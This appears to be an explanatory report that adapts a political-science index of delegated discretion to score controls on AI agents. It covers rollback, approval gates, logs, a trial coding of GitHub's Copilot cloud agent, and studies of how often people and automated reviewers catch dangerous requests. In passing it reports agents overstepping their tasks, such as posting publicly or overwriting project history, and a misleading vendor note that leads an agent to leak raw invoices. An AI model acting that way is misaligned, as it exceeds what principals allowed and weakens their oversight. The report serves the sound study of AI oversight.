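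When software cannot exactly reverse an action, it can take a compensating action that leads to an acceptable equivalent. *POLAR* (2026) traces agents' use of compensating actions to the Saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987. Each step of a long task has a counter-step, and after a failure the software runs the counter-steps in reverse order. If the furniture maker's agent orders timber, books a van and then cannot pay the deposit, it cancels the van and then the timber, though the firm may still owe a cancellation fee. In SagaLLM (2025), a language model writes the counter-steps while it plans the work. STRATUS (2026) gives a separate undo agent a running list of executed actions and uses a severity score to decide whether to keep each batch.

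Delayed execution is the only one of these methods that helps with an e-mail to an outsider. The software holds the message for a set time, and cancelling it during that time prevents it from being sent. The same delay would make the bank transfer cancellable. The length of the delay matters, because a manager who checks the queue at five o'clock can't use her right to cancel if messages are held for only thirty seconds.

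Rolling back an agent is much easier than reversing its effects on the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the changes the agent has made elsewhere, which software can only sometimes reverse. If only the context is rolled back, the agent may lose all record of having paid an invoice and pay it again. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the context and the working environment together and keeps notes from the abandoned attempt.

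*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works. Even fewer works included a way to reverse an effect that had already left the system, such as a payment or a deletion.

The ability to roll back an action also counts as a cancellation right only if the principal can use it. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) describes tasks whose effects become final if certain conditions hold and are otherwise rolled back or compensated for, without a decision by the principal. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent has a rollback tool and is told to use it when its current approach is no longer worth continuing. The tool may well make the agent better at its task, but the agent decides when to use it.

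As Epstein and O'Halloran describe it, the Line Item Veto Act also let the delegate, the President, cancel individual spending items and certain targeted tax benefits that Congress had enacted. A power to cancel adds to the delegate's authority when the delegate holds it, so the coder should answer no.

### The veto after Chadha

The history of the legislative veto shows why a coder should look beyond a statute's text. The Immigration and Nationality Act let either house of Congress invalidate, by resolution, an executive decision to let a deportable immigrant stay. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional because an act of this kind has to pass both houses and go to the President. Ballotpedia's *Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) v. Chadha* excerpts the majority opinion. Teaching American History's *Immigration and Naturalization Service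 v. Chadha* gives the vote as 7 to 2 and summarises the dissent by Justice White, who argued that modern government needs more flexibility than the majority allowed.

Congress kept writing vetoes into laws after the ruling took away their legal force. In Epstein and O'Halloran's sample, 12.4 percent of the laws from before the ruling contain a veto, compared with 17.5 percent of the laws from after it. With 257 laws in total, these shares correspond to about 27 of 217 laws and 7 of 40. The rise means little, since it would disappear if two fewer of the later laws contained a veto.

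The yes-or-no coding treats both groups alike. In a law with a delegation ratio of 0.4, a veto lowers the discretion index by 0.4/14, or about 0.03, whether Congress passed the law in 1975 or 1990.

The later vetoes also deserve some credit in the scoring, because agencies that depend on annual funding have a reason to respect a committee's wishes even when no court would make them. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha* counts more than 400 new vetoes, most of them giving the power to a committee, and describes them as a practical accommodation between agencies and committees. According to Legis1, which covers Congress, the service's 2026 report cites a survey that found nearly 1,000 by the end of 2013.

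An AI agent has no budget to protect, so it lacks that reason to comply. The furniture maker's cancel button is an instructed control if it only sends the agent a message asking it to stop, and an enforced control if it removes the transfer from the bank's queue. The coding sheet should also give the date someone last tested the button on a real but harmless payment.

The Court also held the veto clause to be severable, so the rest of the Act survived and the executive kept its authority without Congress's check on it. An agent can likewise keep editing files without a check if the disk that stores its snapshots fills up. Waghmare and Sufi's design avoids this by making the authority to edit depend on the check. The surrounding software must confirm that it has saved a copy before the edit, or the edit counts as irreversible. In their tests, the edit did not go ahead whenever the copy was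 unavailable.

### Logs and reports

A log can be the counterpart of a statutory reporting duty. The software around the model writes an entry for every tool call, with the time, the exact request and the result. Because the agent does not write these entries, it cannot leave one out by mistake. A daily summary is easier for the owner to read, but if the agent writes it, the summary may contain the same misreading that caused a bad payment. The coder should record a yes for either one if the deployment requires it, and note who writes it. A closing message such as "All invoices paid" does not count if the agent can choose not to send it.

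Claude Code provides a small documented example of both forms. Its rewind feature does not restore files that are links to other locations. When it skips such files, it reports the number to the user in a warning. It writes their names to a debug log only if the user turned on debug logging before the rewind, so the log doesn't help a user who realizes only afterwards that they need the names, which is a common problem with logs.

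A record can also mislead when people correct the agent's work before anyone counts the results. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo 2026) calls this masking. Suppose the agent handles thirty invoices and gets twenty right, and the bookkeeper catches seven of the ten errors. The accounts then show 27 correct payments, and the agent seems 35 percent better than it is. If the owner relies on that figure and decides the bookkeeper no longer needs to check, ten of every thirty payments will be wrong. Azevedo's results come from theory and simulation, but the remedy is simple. The log should record both what the agent proposed and what the firm finally did.

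### Review by an outsider

The General Accounting Office, which appears in the statutory question, worked for Congress. Direct oversight therefore requires a reviewer who is outside the agency but may work for the principal. By analogy, the furniture maker's own bookkeeper can be the reviewer if she does not run the agent, but not the employee who set it up and adjusts its instructions, or another copy of the agent.

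For example, a deployment would be coded yes if it required the firm's auditor to select thirty payments every quarter, compare them with the invoices and bank statements, and report to the owner. The auditor has to choose the payments because an agent or operator could leave out problematic ones. The audit also has to be a definite duty. A clause that allows an audit at any time but is never used resembles Congress's general power to ask questions, which the coders of statutes excluded.

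A co-author reviewed the labels in Waghmare and Sufi's paper, approving most of the ratings in batches after seeing an AI system's proposals. Waghmare and Sufi say plainly that this is not independent agreement. The review was useful because it exposed unclear rules, but a coder should not record such a check as outside review.

Reviewing a sample of an agent's work shows the owner how often the agent errs but does little to improve the results directly. In one of Azevedo's examples, an agent is right 55 percent of the time and a reviewer catches 65 percent of the errors in the work she examines. She has to examine at least 85 percent of the work to make 80 percent of it correct. If she examines a tenth, about 58 percent is correct by the same formula. An audit of thirty payments a quarter is useful only if the owner acts on the findings, for example by lowering the approval threshold.

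### Appeals by the people affected

An appeal gives people a say after a decision, unlike a public hearing, which comes before it. If the furniture maker's agent has already deducted 300 euros for two missing chairs, the supplier needs to be able to send the signed delivery note to someone who can order the rest of the payment. A complaints address does not qualify as an appeal if the agent answers it itself and has no power to change the deduction.

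European law requires such a route in some cases. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If an organisation makes such a decision because it is necessary for a contract or the person has consented, that person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The article protects natural persons, so it does not cover a supplier that is a limited company. It might cover a self-employed upholsterer, if losing 300 euros counts as a significant effect.

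If the manager actually decides on each deduction, the decision is no longer based solely on automated processing, so this right to contest it doesn't apply. Adding an approval gate could therefore remove an appeal while leaving the total count of categories unchanged.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles people affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An explanation may help the upholsterer argue her case, but Article 86 does not itself require anyone to reconsider the decision.

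A legal right also exists whether or not the firm has set up anything to honour it. The coder should answer yes only if the deployment includes a working way for people to exercise the right, and should record the legal right separately as a baseline. Otherwise, a right in the regulation with nobody at the firm to receive complaints would be coded the same as a staffed appeals desk.

### Refunds and indemnities

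Compensation is the weakest match of the five. Congress sets compensation when it passes a law, for groups it expects the policy to hurt, whereas a refund usually follows a mistake. The term is also easy to confuse with "compensating action", which is a step that repairs a result. Statutory compensation leaves the result in place and pays the people it harms.

Under the proposed question, as under the statutory version, compensation counts as a constraint only if the delegate does not set the terms. Suppose the furniture maker promises every supplier one percent of the bill for each month that the agent pays late. The answer is then yes, because the agent does not decide the amount. If the agent may offer whatever sum seems likely to calm an angry supplier, the firm has given it another decision to make, and the compensation counts as one of the agent's capability items.

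A vendor's indemnity, a promise to cover the firm's losses, fits even less well. It can matter a great deal to the furniture maker after a forged invoice, but it compensates the principal rather than the people the agent's actions affect, and it removes none of the agent's choices. The coder would answer no to the proposed question, but can record the indemnity in a note, with the maximum the vendor will pay and the kinds of loss it excludes.

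## A trial coding of agent deployments

The fourteen proposed questions have definite answers only for a particular deployment, so two people who answer them for "Claude Code" could disagree and both be right. In Manual mode the user reviews most actions, and in auto mode a second model does. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, terminal sessions normally start in auto mode for customers on a Pro, Max or Team plan and in Manual mode for those on an Enterprise plan. They also start in Manual mode when a script runs the program with nobody at the terminal.

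### The coding sheet

The sheet below is a new proposal, except that the distinction between "no" and "not found" comes from Staufer and colleagues.

| Field | What the coder enters |
|---|---|
| Deployment | Product, version, plan, interface, principal and date |
| Capability items | Each thing the agent can do, and whether it leaves a substantive choice |
| Answer for each category | Yes, no (someone has confirmed the absence) or not found |
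| Evidence | The document and its date, or the setting as seen on screen |
| Force | Enforced, instructed or unclear |
| Scope | The whole deployment, or the numbered items the control covers |
| Switch | Who can turn the control off: the agent, the user, an administrator or the vendor |
| Details | Amounts, periods and renewals, what an approver sees, who can undo an action, and when someone last tested the control |

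The coder should code the settings in force rather than all those available. GitHub, a platform where developers store and review code, offers a coding agent called Copilot cloud agent that works on GitHub's servers. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains that an organisation's administrators can turn the agent's firewall on or off for every repository (a project's store of code) or let each repository decide, which is the default. Large companies also have an enterprise level, where policies set a baseline that each organisation's owners can restrict further. A coder may therefore have to check the enterprise, organisation and repository settings to find out whether the firewall is on.

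The same request can be an instructed or an enforced control, depending on where the user writes it. A Claude Code user might put "ask me before you push code" in the project's file of standing instructions. Anthropic explains that this file influences what the model tries to do but doesn't change what the software allows. If the user writes the request as a permission rule instead, the software asks every time, even in the mode that bypasses most checks. Both versions are coded "yes" for approval by the principal, and the "force" field records whether the control is instructed or enforced.

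The "switch" field matters because a gate that is on at the start of a session may not stay on. An employer can make every terminal session start in Manual mode, but employees can still switch to auto mode unless the employer disables it. In a recent version, Anthropic added an option to the shell command approval prompt that lets the user switch to auto mode. A user who selects it approves that command and gives up the chance to review most later ones.

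A coder may put a control in two categories only if the control passes a separate test for each. The coder can check this by imagining the control without one of its features. Plan mode in Claude Code passes both tests. Without the approval, the agent would still have to write a plan before editing anything, and without the plan, the edits would still need the user's approval. The bookkeeper's agreement to a payment passes only the test for approval.

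For constraint frequency, a control on particular items counts once for each item it covers. A control on the whole deployment counts only once, and the "scope" field records how widely it applies.

### Controls with no statutory counterpart

Stop buttons, sandboxes and identity checks are common ways to control agents, but none of them is on Epstein and O'Halloran's list.

A sandbox counts in the delegation ratio r and not in the constraint ratio f, because it puts files, programs or websites out of the agent's reach and so falls under the rule for a missing tool. If the agent may ask to act outside the sandbox, as Codex may, those actions are capability items with an approval gate, and the gate counts in f. Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxing or similar isolation for only nine of the thirty agents in their Index.

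Some identity checks establish who is giving the agent instructions. Copilot cloud agent takes tasks only from people with write access to the repository, and GitHub never passes it comments from anyone else. This restriction protects the firm's authority over the agent without changing the agent's discretion over how to do a task, so it belongs in neither r nor f.

Other identity checks help outsiders recognise the agent. Seven of the thirty agents in the Index publish stable identifiers and network addresses, while six appear to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signs each web request, so websites can verify where it came from. Because a signature makes a record of the agent's actions harder to dispute, the coder should note the signature next to the reporting category but not count it again.

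The stop button is the hardest control to categorize. It most resembles Congress's power to repeal a law. It is not a cancellation right, because it does not annul what the agent has already done, or a consent requirement, because the agent needs no one's approval to continue. Recording the repeal power would not have helped coders distinguish between statutes, since Congress can repeal any of them, but agents differ in whether and how they can be stopped. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four that run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

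This variation is a good reason to add a fifteenth category, but doing so would change every old score. A law with k categories would have a constraint ratio of k/15 instead of k/14, so its discretion index would rise by rk/210. The index for the Trade Agreements Act of 1979, with seven categories, would rise from 0.203 to 0.217. The index for the budget act of 1990, with twelve, would rise from 0.023 to 0.032, an increase of 40 percent.

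The order of the laws could also change. A law with a delegation ratio of 0.03 and constraints in three categories now scores 0.0236, just above the budget act. If the scheme had fifteen categories, the law would score 0.024, well below the budget act. If coders instead counted the power of repeal as a constraint in every law, the trade act would have eight of the fifteen categories, and its index would fall to 0.19.

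It seems better to keep fourteen categories for the index and list stop buttons, sandboxes and identity checks on separate lines of the sheet. Someone comparing only agents could calculate a second index with fifteen categories, as long as it has a different name.

### Copilot cloud agent with its default settings

Staufer and colleagues left GitHub Copilot out of their Index because they included only general-purpose agents. Anyone coding Copilot's controls therefore has to start from GitHub's documentation. Suppose the furniture maker uses Copilot cloud agent to maintain its web shop, with GitHub's default settings and no extra rules. A developer assigns the agent a task, and the agent changes the code on a branch, a separate line of changes. A person then decides whether to merge the result into the shop's program.

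GitHub also lets users set up automations, which run the agent on a schedule or after an event, so a person doesn't have to start each task. These would be a separate deployment and need their own sheet.

The main source is GitHub's description of the agent's risks and the protections against them. It supports a list of five capability items:

| Capability item | Does it leave a substantive choice? |
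|---|---|
| Read the repository's code | No |
| Write code on one branch | Yes |
| Contact permitted internet hosts | Yes, which hosts to contact and what to send them |
| Prepare a draft pull request | No |
| Set off the repository's automated workflows, such as tests | No, the repository determines which ones run |

Two of the five items leave a choice, so r is 0.40. The fourteen answers are as follows:

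| Category | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by the principal | Yes | Workflows run on the agent's code only after a user with write access reviews it and clicks a button |
| Approval by someone else | Not found | The developer who requested the work cannot approve it, but this concerns merging, which the agent cannot do |
| Consultation | Yes | Copilot code review gives a second opinion, and the agent tries to fix the problems it finds |
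| Public hearings | Not found | Colleagues can see the draft, but the shop's customers get no notice |
| Prescribed steps | Yes | The agent's code goes through scans for security flaws, exposed passwords and vulnerable packages |
| Spending limits | Not found | GitHub measures use in AI credits, but a unit of measurement is not a cap |
| Time limits | Not found | GitHub destroys the agent's environment when a session ends, but that does not fix when the session ends |
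| Limits on sub-agents | Not found | No relevant control |
| Exemptions | Not found | The single permitted branch describes the power, like a list of permitted merchants |
| Cancellation right | Yes | Code on the branch stays there unless someone discards it |
| Reporting | Yes | Administrators can read session logs, and each of the agent's changes links to its log |
| Direct oversight | Not found | The logs are available, but no outsider has a duty to read them |
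| Appeals | Not found | No relevant control |
| Compensations | Not found | No relevant control |

Five categories are present, so f is 5/14, or 0.36, and the discretion index is 0.40 × 9/14, or 0.26. The other nine answers are all "not found", because vendors seldom announce that a control is missing. Someone with access to the firm's account could settle several of them quickly. For example, the billing settings would show whether the firm has set a spending cap.

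The score leaves out what may be the strongest control, which is that a human must review and merge the agent's drafts and the agent cannot approve or merge them. Because merging is not one of the agent's powers, the rule for reserved decisions puts this control in r. Approval is coded "yes" only because of the button that starts the workflows, which the firm can make unnecessary by changing a setting.

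A coder might treat writing and merging the code as a single action that takes effect when a person merges it. The coder would then mark approval as "yes" because of the merge, and would count discarding a draft as a refusal of consent, not a cancellation. That leaves four categories and an index of 0.29. Both readings are defensible, but a coder who switched between them could count the same human decision as both an approval and a cancellation.

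GitHub describes the agent as checking its own code by default, but this description does not establish whether the surrounding software runs the scans or the agent has to start them. The coder should therefore enter "unclear" for the force of these controls. The firm can also disable these tools. If it did, and let workflows run automatically, only the cancellation right and reporting would remain, and the index would rise to 0.34.

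Turning off the firewall would let the agent send the firm's code anywhere, the risk GitHub cites for restricting internet access, but it would not change the index. The third capability item would become "contact any internet host", which would still be one item that leaves a choice.

The list of items affects the index more than most of the disputed categories do, because with so few items a single judgement can halve or double the index. Choosing a third-party package could count as a sixth item, since it brings in code that neither the firm nor the agent wrote. The coding above treats it as a case of writing code, under the rule for sub-points. Listing it separately would raise r to 3/6 and the index to 0.32. If the coder instead kept five items but decided that contacting permitted hosts leaves no substantive choice, r would fall to 1/5 and the index to 0.13.

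The documents also conflict on one item, the creation of pull requests. GitHub refers to draft pull requests that the agent creates, but Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* says the agent prepares its changes without automatically creating a pull request. The two may describe different versions or different ways of starting a task. If the item were removed, r would rise from 2/5 to 2/4, although the agent could do less. The firm can check by giving the agent a harmless task and watching whether it creates a pull request.

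### Two deployments with the same index

An invented pair of purchasing agents shows what the fourteen yes-or-no answers miss even when the coder gets all of them right. Each deployment has 20 capability items, eight of which leave a substantive choice, so r is 0.40 for both. Both have the same seven constraint categories, which makes f 0.50 and the discretion index 0.20. They differ in how often they use the controls:

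| Control | Uses in deployment A | Uses in deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's approval | 4 | 1 |
| Prescribed check | 4 | 1 |
| Cancellation right | 3 | 1 |
| Consultation | 2 | 1 |
| Monthly spending cap, whole deployment | 1 | 1 |
| Expiry date, whole deployment | 1 | 1 |
| Activity log, whole deployment | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 7 |

Suppose four of the items involve spending. In deployment A, the manager must approve all four. In deployment B, she approves only payments to new suppliers, and the agent can place orders, pay existing suppliers and issue refunds without her.

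Constraint frequency, the measure from the research on European laws, is 16/20, or 0.80, for A and 7/20, or 0.35, for B. Replacing f with constraint frequency in the formula gives an index of 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 for A and 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.26 for B. This substitution is a new proposal that nobody has tested against the behaviour of agents. Unlike the original index, it reflects the fact that B leaves more of its powers without a specific control.

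The substitution allows more constraints than items, a problem the original formula avoids. Franchino and colleagues treat the number of provisions as the maximum number of constraints, or at most one per provision. But an agent's payments, coded as a single item, might require a check, an approval and a cancellation period. A deployment with 24 uses and 20 items would have a frequency of 1.20 and a meaningless index of −0.08.

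Counting each deployment-wide control once for every item it covers would make this worse. If the cap covers four items and the expiry date and log each cover all 20, these three controls alone would add 44 uses to each deployment, putting both frequencies above two.

Frequency also doesn't measure where the controls are. Deployment A would have the same score if most of its checks applied to items that leave the agent no choice. A useful third number is therefore how many of the eight discretionary items have no specific control. This number is at least four in deployment B, because four uses cannot cover more than four items. It could be zero in deployment A, but the coder has to check the "scope" field to find out.

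### Agreement between two coders

Two coders should complete the sheet independently before they discuss it, as Epstein and O'Halloran's coders generally did. Staufer and colleagues instead had second annotators review existing entries, and discussion resolved discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields (fewer than 3 percent). This figure does not measure how often two people would agree if they worked separately, because accepting an existing entry is easier than finding the answer.

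Raw agreement can also mislead, because two coders who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this problem, corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers yes. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

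Suppose that two coders answer the consultation question for 40 deployments, with "not found" treated as a no:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Coder A: no | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The two coders agree on 32 of the 40 deployments, so pₒ is 0.80. Chance agreement is (14/40 × 10/40) + (26/40 × 30/40), or 0.575. Kappa is therefore 0.225/0.425, or about 0.53, which is much less impressive than 80 percent agreement. Coder A alone answered yes six times and coder B alone only twice, so A may be counting agents that are merely allowed to ask for advice. The coders should clarify the rule and then test it on new deployments, because agreement on cases they have already discussed is weak evidence that the rule works.

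Kappa can be low for a rare category even when the coders agree on most cases. Suppose both coders find no public hearing in 37 of the 40 deployments, only A finds one in two of the others, and only B finds one in the last. They agree on 92.5 percent of cases, but kappa is about −0.03 because two coders who almost always answer no would agree about that often by chance. A study should report the full table for each category and include some deployments that are likely to have the rare controls. A single kappa for all fourteen categories could be high just because both coders know that logs are common and appeals are rare.

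Coders will probably agree most often on spending caps, which have an amount and a period. They are more likely to disagree about these:

- Approval and cancellation, when an agent's work has some effect immediately and a larger effect after a person accepts it, as with Copilot's branch.
- Approval by the principal and by someone else. In a company, one coder may treat the developer who clicks the button as acting for the firm, while another treats her as a separate employee. The constraint ratio would be the same, but kappa would fall for both categories. A simple rule is that whoever assigned the task counts as the principal.
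- Consultation and prescribed steps, when the step is a review by another system.
- Time limits, when a session ends but a schedule can start the next one.

Prescribed steps are also difficult to code because they can look so different from one another. Franchino and colleagues found that automated classifiers may miss provisions in categories where the wording varies, such as rulemaking requirements. Descriptions of a scan for passwords, a dry run and a written plan share few words too, so a coder who searches the documentation for familiar terms could easily overlook one of these steps.

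The coders also have to agree on the capability items before they can compare r or constraint frequency. Each coder should first make a separate list, and the study should report how much the lists differ. If the coders receive a finished list, their agreement will look better, but the study won't test the judgement that had the largest effect on Copilot's score.

### Gaps and errors in the documents

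Two coders can agree closely and still be wrong if they are reading the same incomplete documents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact. Information was missing in 66 percent of these fields for business agents, 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat agents. If the documentation of constraints has similar gaps, business agents will appear to have fewer constraints than chat agents even when their controls are the same.

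Some of the missing information exists only inside the firm that uses the agent. On platforms where businesses build their own agents, the vendor supplies the tools and optional protections, and the customer configures them. Even with complete vendor documents, a coder could not tell whether the furniture maker had turned off an approval requirement. The coder would need an export of the settings or, better still, a test with a harmless action.

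Public statements can also misrepresent what software does. Perplexity, the company behind the Comet browser agent, publishes the names its software uses to identify itself to websites. Staufer and colleagues cite a report by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that Perplexity also used undeclared crawlers with generic identifiers to get around websites' blocks. Two coders who read only Perplexity's documentation would have agreed in recording an identity check.

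## What usage records, studies and incidents show about how far controls bind

A control can be documented and switched on without changing anything the agent does. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) separates three findings that reports on agents often merge: that documents describe a control, that someone has watched it operate, and that it changed an outcome. The first finding holds for the furniture maker's approval step if the settings require approval, the second if a prompt reaches the manager before a large payment, and the third only if she stops or alters a payment that would otherwise have gone out. A "yes" on the coding sheet establishes the first finding and sometimes the second.

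### Approval in everyday use

Most of the usage figures come from Anthropic, which can see how people use Claude Code but has a commercial interest in showing that users need fewer prompts. In August 2026 it reported that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

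An approval rate alone can't show whether people read the prompts. If three requests in a hundred deserve a refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 97 percent, but so does someone who refuses three at random and stops almost none of the bad ones. To support the view that people don't read the prompts, Anthropic notes that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. This suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user who rejects one may just prefer a different approach.

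As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the terminal version had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks. A coder who relied on the default settings at that time would have recorded an approval gate for all of those sessions.

Approval gates also weaken as people gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as steadily growing trust. Some of the rise may occur because people who dislike giving an agent freedom are less likely to reach 750 sessions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners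 described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure, so repeated approval may reflect habit or a deadline instead of trust.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same change in how people review agents' code. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on GitHub, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half, and requests for changes fell by half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent from the first tenth of the reviewers' experience to the last.

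Approval of code written by humans did not rise in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload fits the data best, partly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. The same pattern would appear if the agents' code had improved and left less to criticise. All four main agents received updates during the period, and the data contain no measure of defects, so the study cannot separate careless approval from deserved approval.

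### How many bad requests people catch

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent.

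In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny twelve requests each, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, which briefly describes the next action, participants denied 45 percent of the unsafe requests.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of e-mail and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as posting publicly that the user was away. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these overreaching actions.

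A much larger but looser data set comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players made 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 games.

| Setting | Bad requests | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid testers | One in each session | 13.6% |
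| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| scalex.dev's game | Mixed with routine commands | About 67% |

The most likely reason for the wide range is that the reviewers had different expectations. Players of the game knew they had to spot threats, and on average half the requests Hossain's volunteers saw were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task and saw one bad prompt among many good ones. But the studies also used different kinds of danger, and nobody has varied only the frequency of bad requests.

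For the furniture maker, the lowest figure is probably the most relevant, because forged invoices are rare and the manager has other work. It may still be too pessimistic, since the testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, while the manager would be sending the firm's money.

Anthropic's study also supports the idea of fatigue. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, not the same person at two times. Yan's experiment offers less support. An automated reviewer cut the prompts from 18 to 10 and still sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, but participants blocked slightly fewer of those actions (53.9 percent) than they did with 18 prompts.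 Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

Some of the errors in Yan's study are also debatable. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task had not requested but many travellers might welcome. Excluding that call, the 34 blocked about 68 percent of the overreach. Only seven of them approved the public post.

### What the approver can see

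Hossain and colleagues designed their experiment around a problem in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A misleading note from a vendor causes the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are approved, and the file name looks ordinary. The request is wrong only because the agent put the raw invoices in the file several steps earlier.

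The study compared four screens, with 20 people using each. The first had the conventional prompt. The second added the exact details of the action, and the third added the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them, so one sentence above the buttons explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

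| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| With the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

All four screens would be coded "yes" for approval by the principal, yet people approved more than twice as many unsafe requests with the first as with the fourth. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of connecting the facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the fourth screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the third, but the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. When a violation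 depended on a chain of steps, the third and fourth screens each had seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

The distinction the economists Aghion and Tirole draw between formal and real authority explains why the screen matters so much. As *Behavioural feasible set* summarises it, formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A manager who relies on the agent's own summary to approve payments has formal authority over all of them, but the agent has much of the real authority. In Hossain and colleagues' design, a separate recorder logs what the agent did, and the consequence statement never relies on the agent's account.

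Better screens can also make people refuse more of everything. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs avoided more of the manipulation, partly because they often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. Their attention also narrowed to the agent, and they became less aware of the manipulative designs. Studies should therefore report the share of legitimate work that still gets through alongside the catch rate. Hossain and colleagues and Yan both report that share, but Anthropic's tester study does not.

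The timing of a prompt can matter for reasons unrelated to safety. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared checks during a long task with a single check at the end. Among 48 participants, checks along the way cut completion time by 13.5 percent, and 81 percent preferred them. Presumably people caught mistakes before the agent built further work on them. That makes approval useful to the furniture maker even when nothing is forged, but the result does not measure how many harmful actions people stopped.

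### Rules that people set in advance

Yan mainly tested whether standing rules protect people better than decisions made one at a time. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. It blocked only 97 of 245 overreaching actions (about 40 percent). The adjusted difference from the group asked to approve each action was 20.1 percentage points.

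The rules worked as written, and "never" rules stopped all 31 actions they covered. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision to them, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Yan assigned some later participants directly to this group to even out group sizes, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

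A fixed limit binds only if the principal decides beforehand, and most people in the study preferred to leave the decision open. On the coding sheet, a deployment with four "ask" rules and one with four "never" rules would both look carefully controlled, but control in the first still depends entirely on the person who answers the prompts. Participants in all three groups also reported a strong sense of control, so asking users whether they feel in control is a poor way to learn whether they are.

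### Automated reviewers

Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic also showed to testers. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode had allowed. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but Anthropic, which sells auto mode, designed the comparison.

The reviewer did worse on a harder test, in which Anthropic collected 52 real cases of Claude going further than an employee wanted. It let 17 percent of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out actions that nobody noticed.

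In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. An instruction to "clean up the PR", for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite a project's history. Anthropic therefore describes the reviewer as an improvement for people who had switched off the prompts, but arguably a step back for anyone who reads each prompt carefully, a group that the tester study suggests is small.

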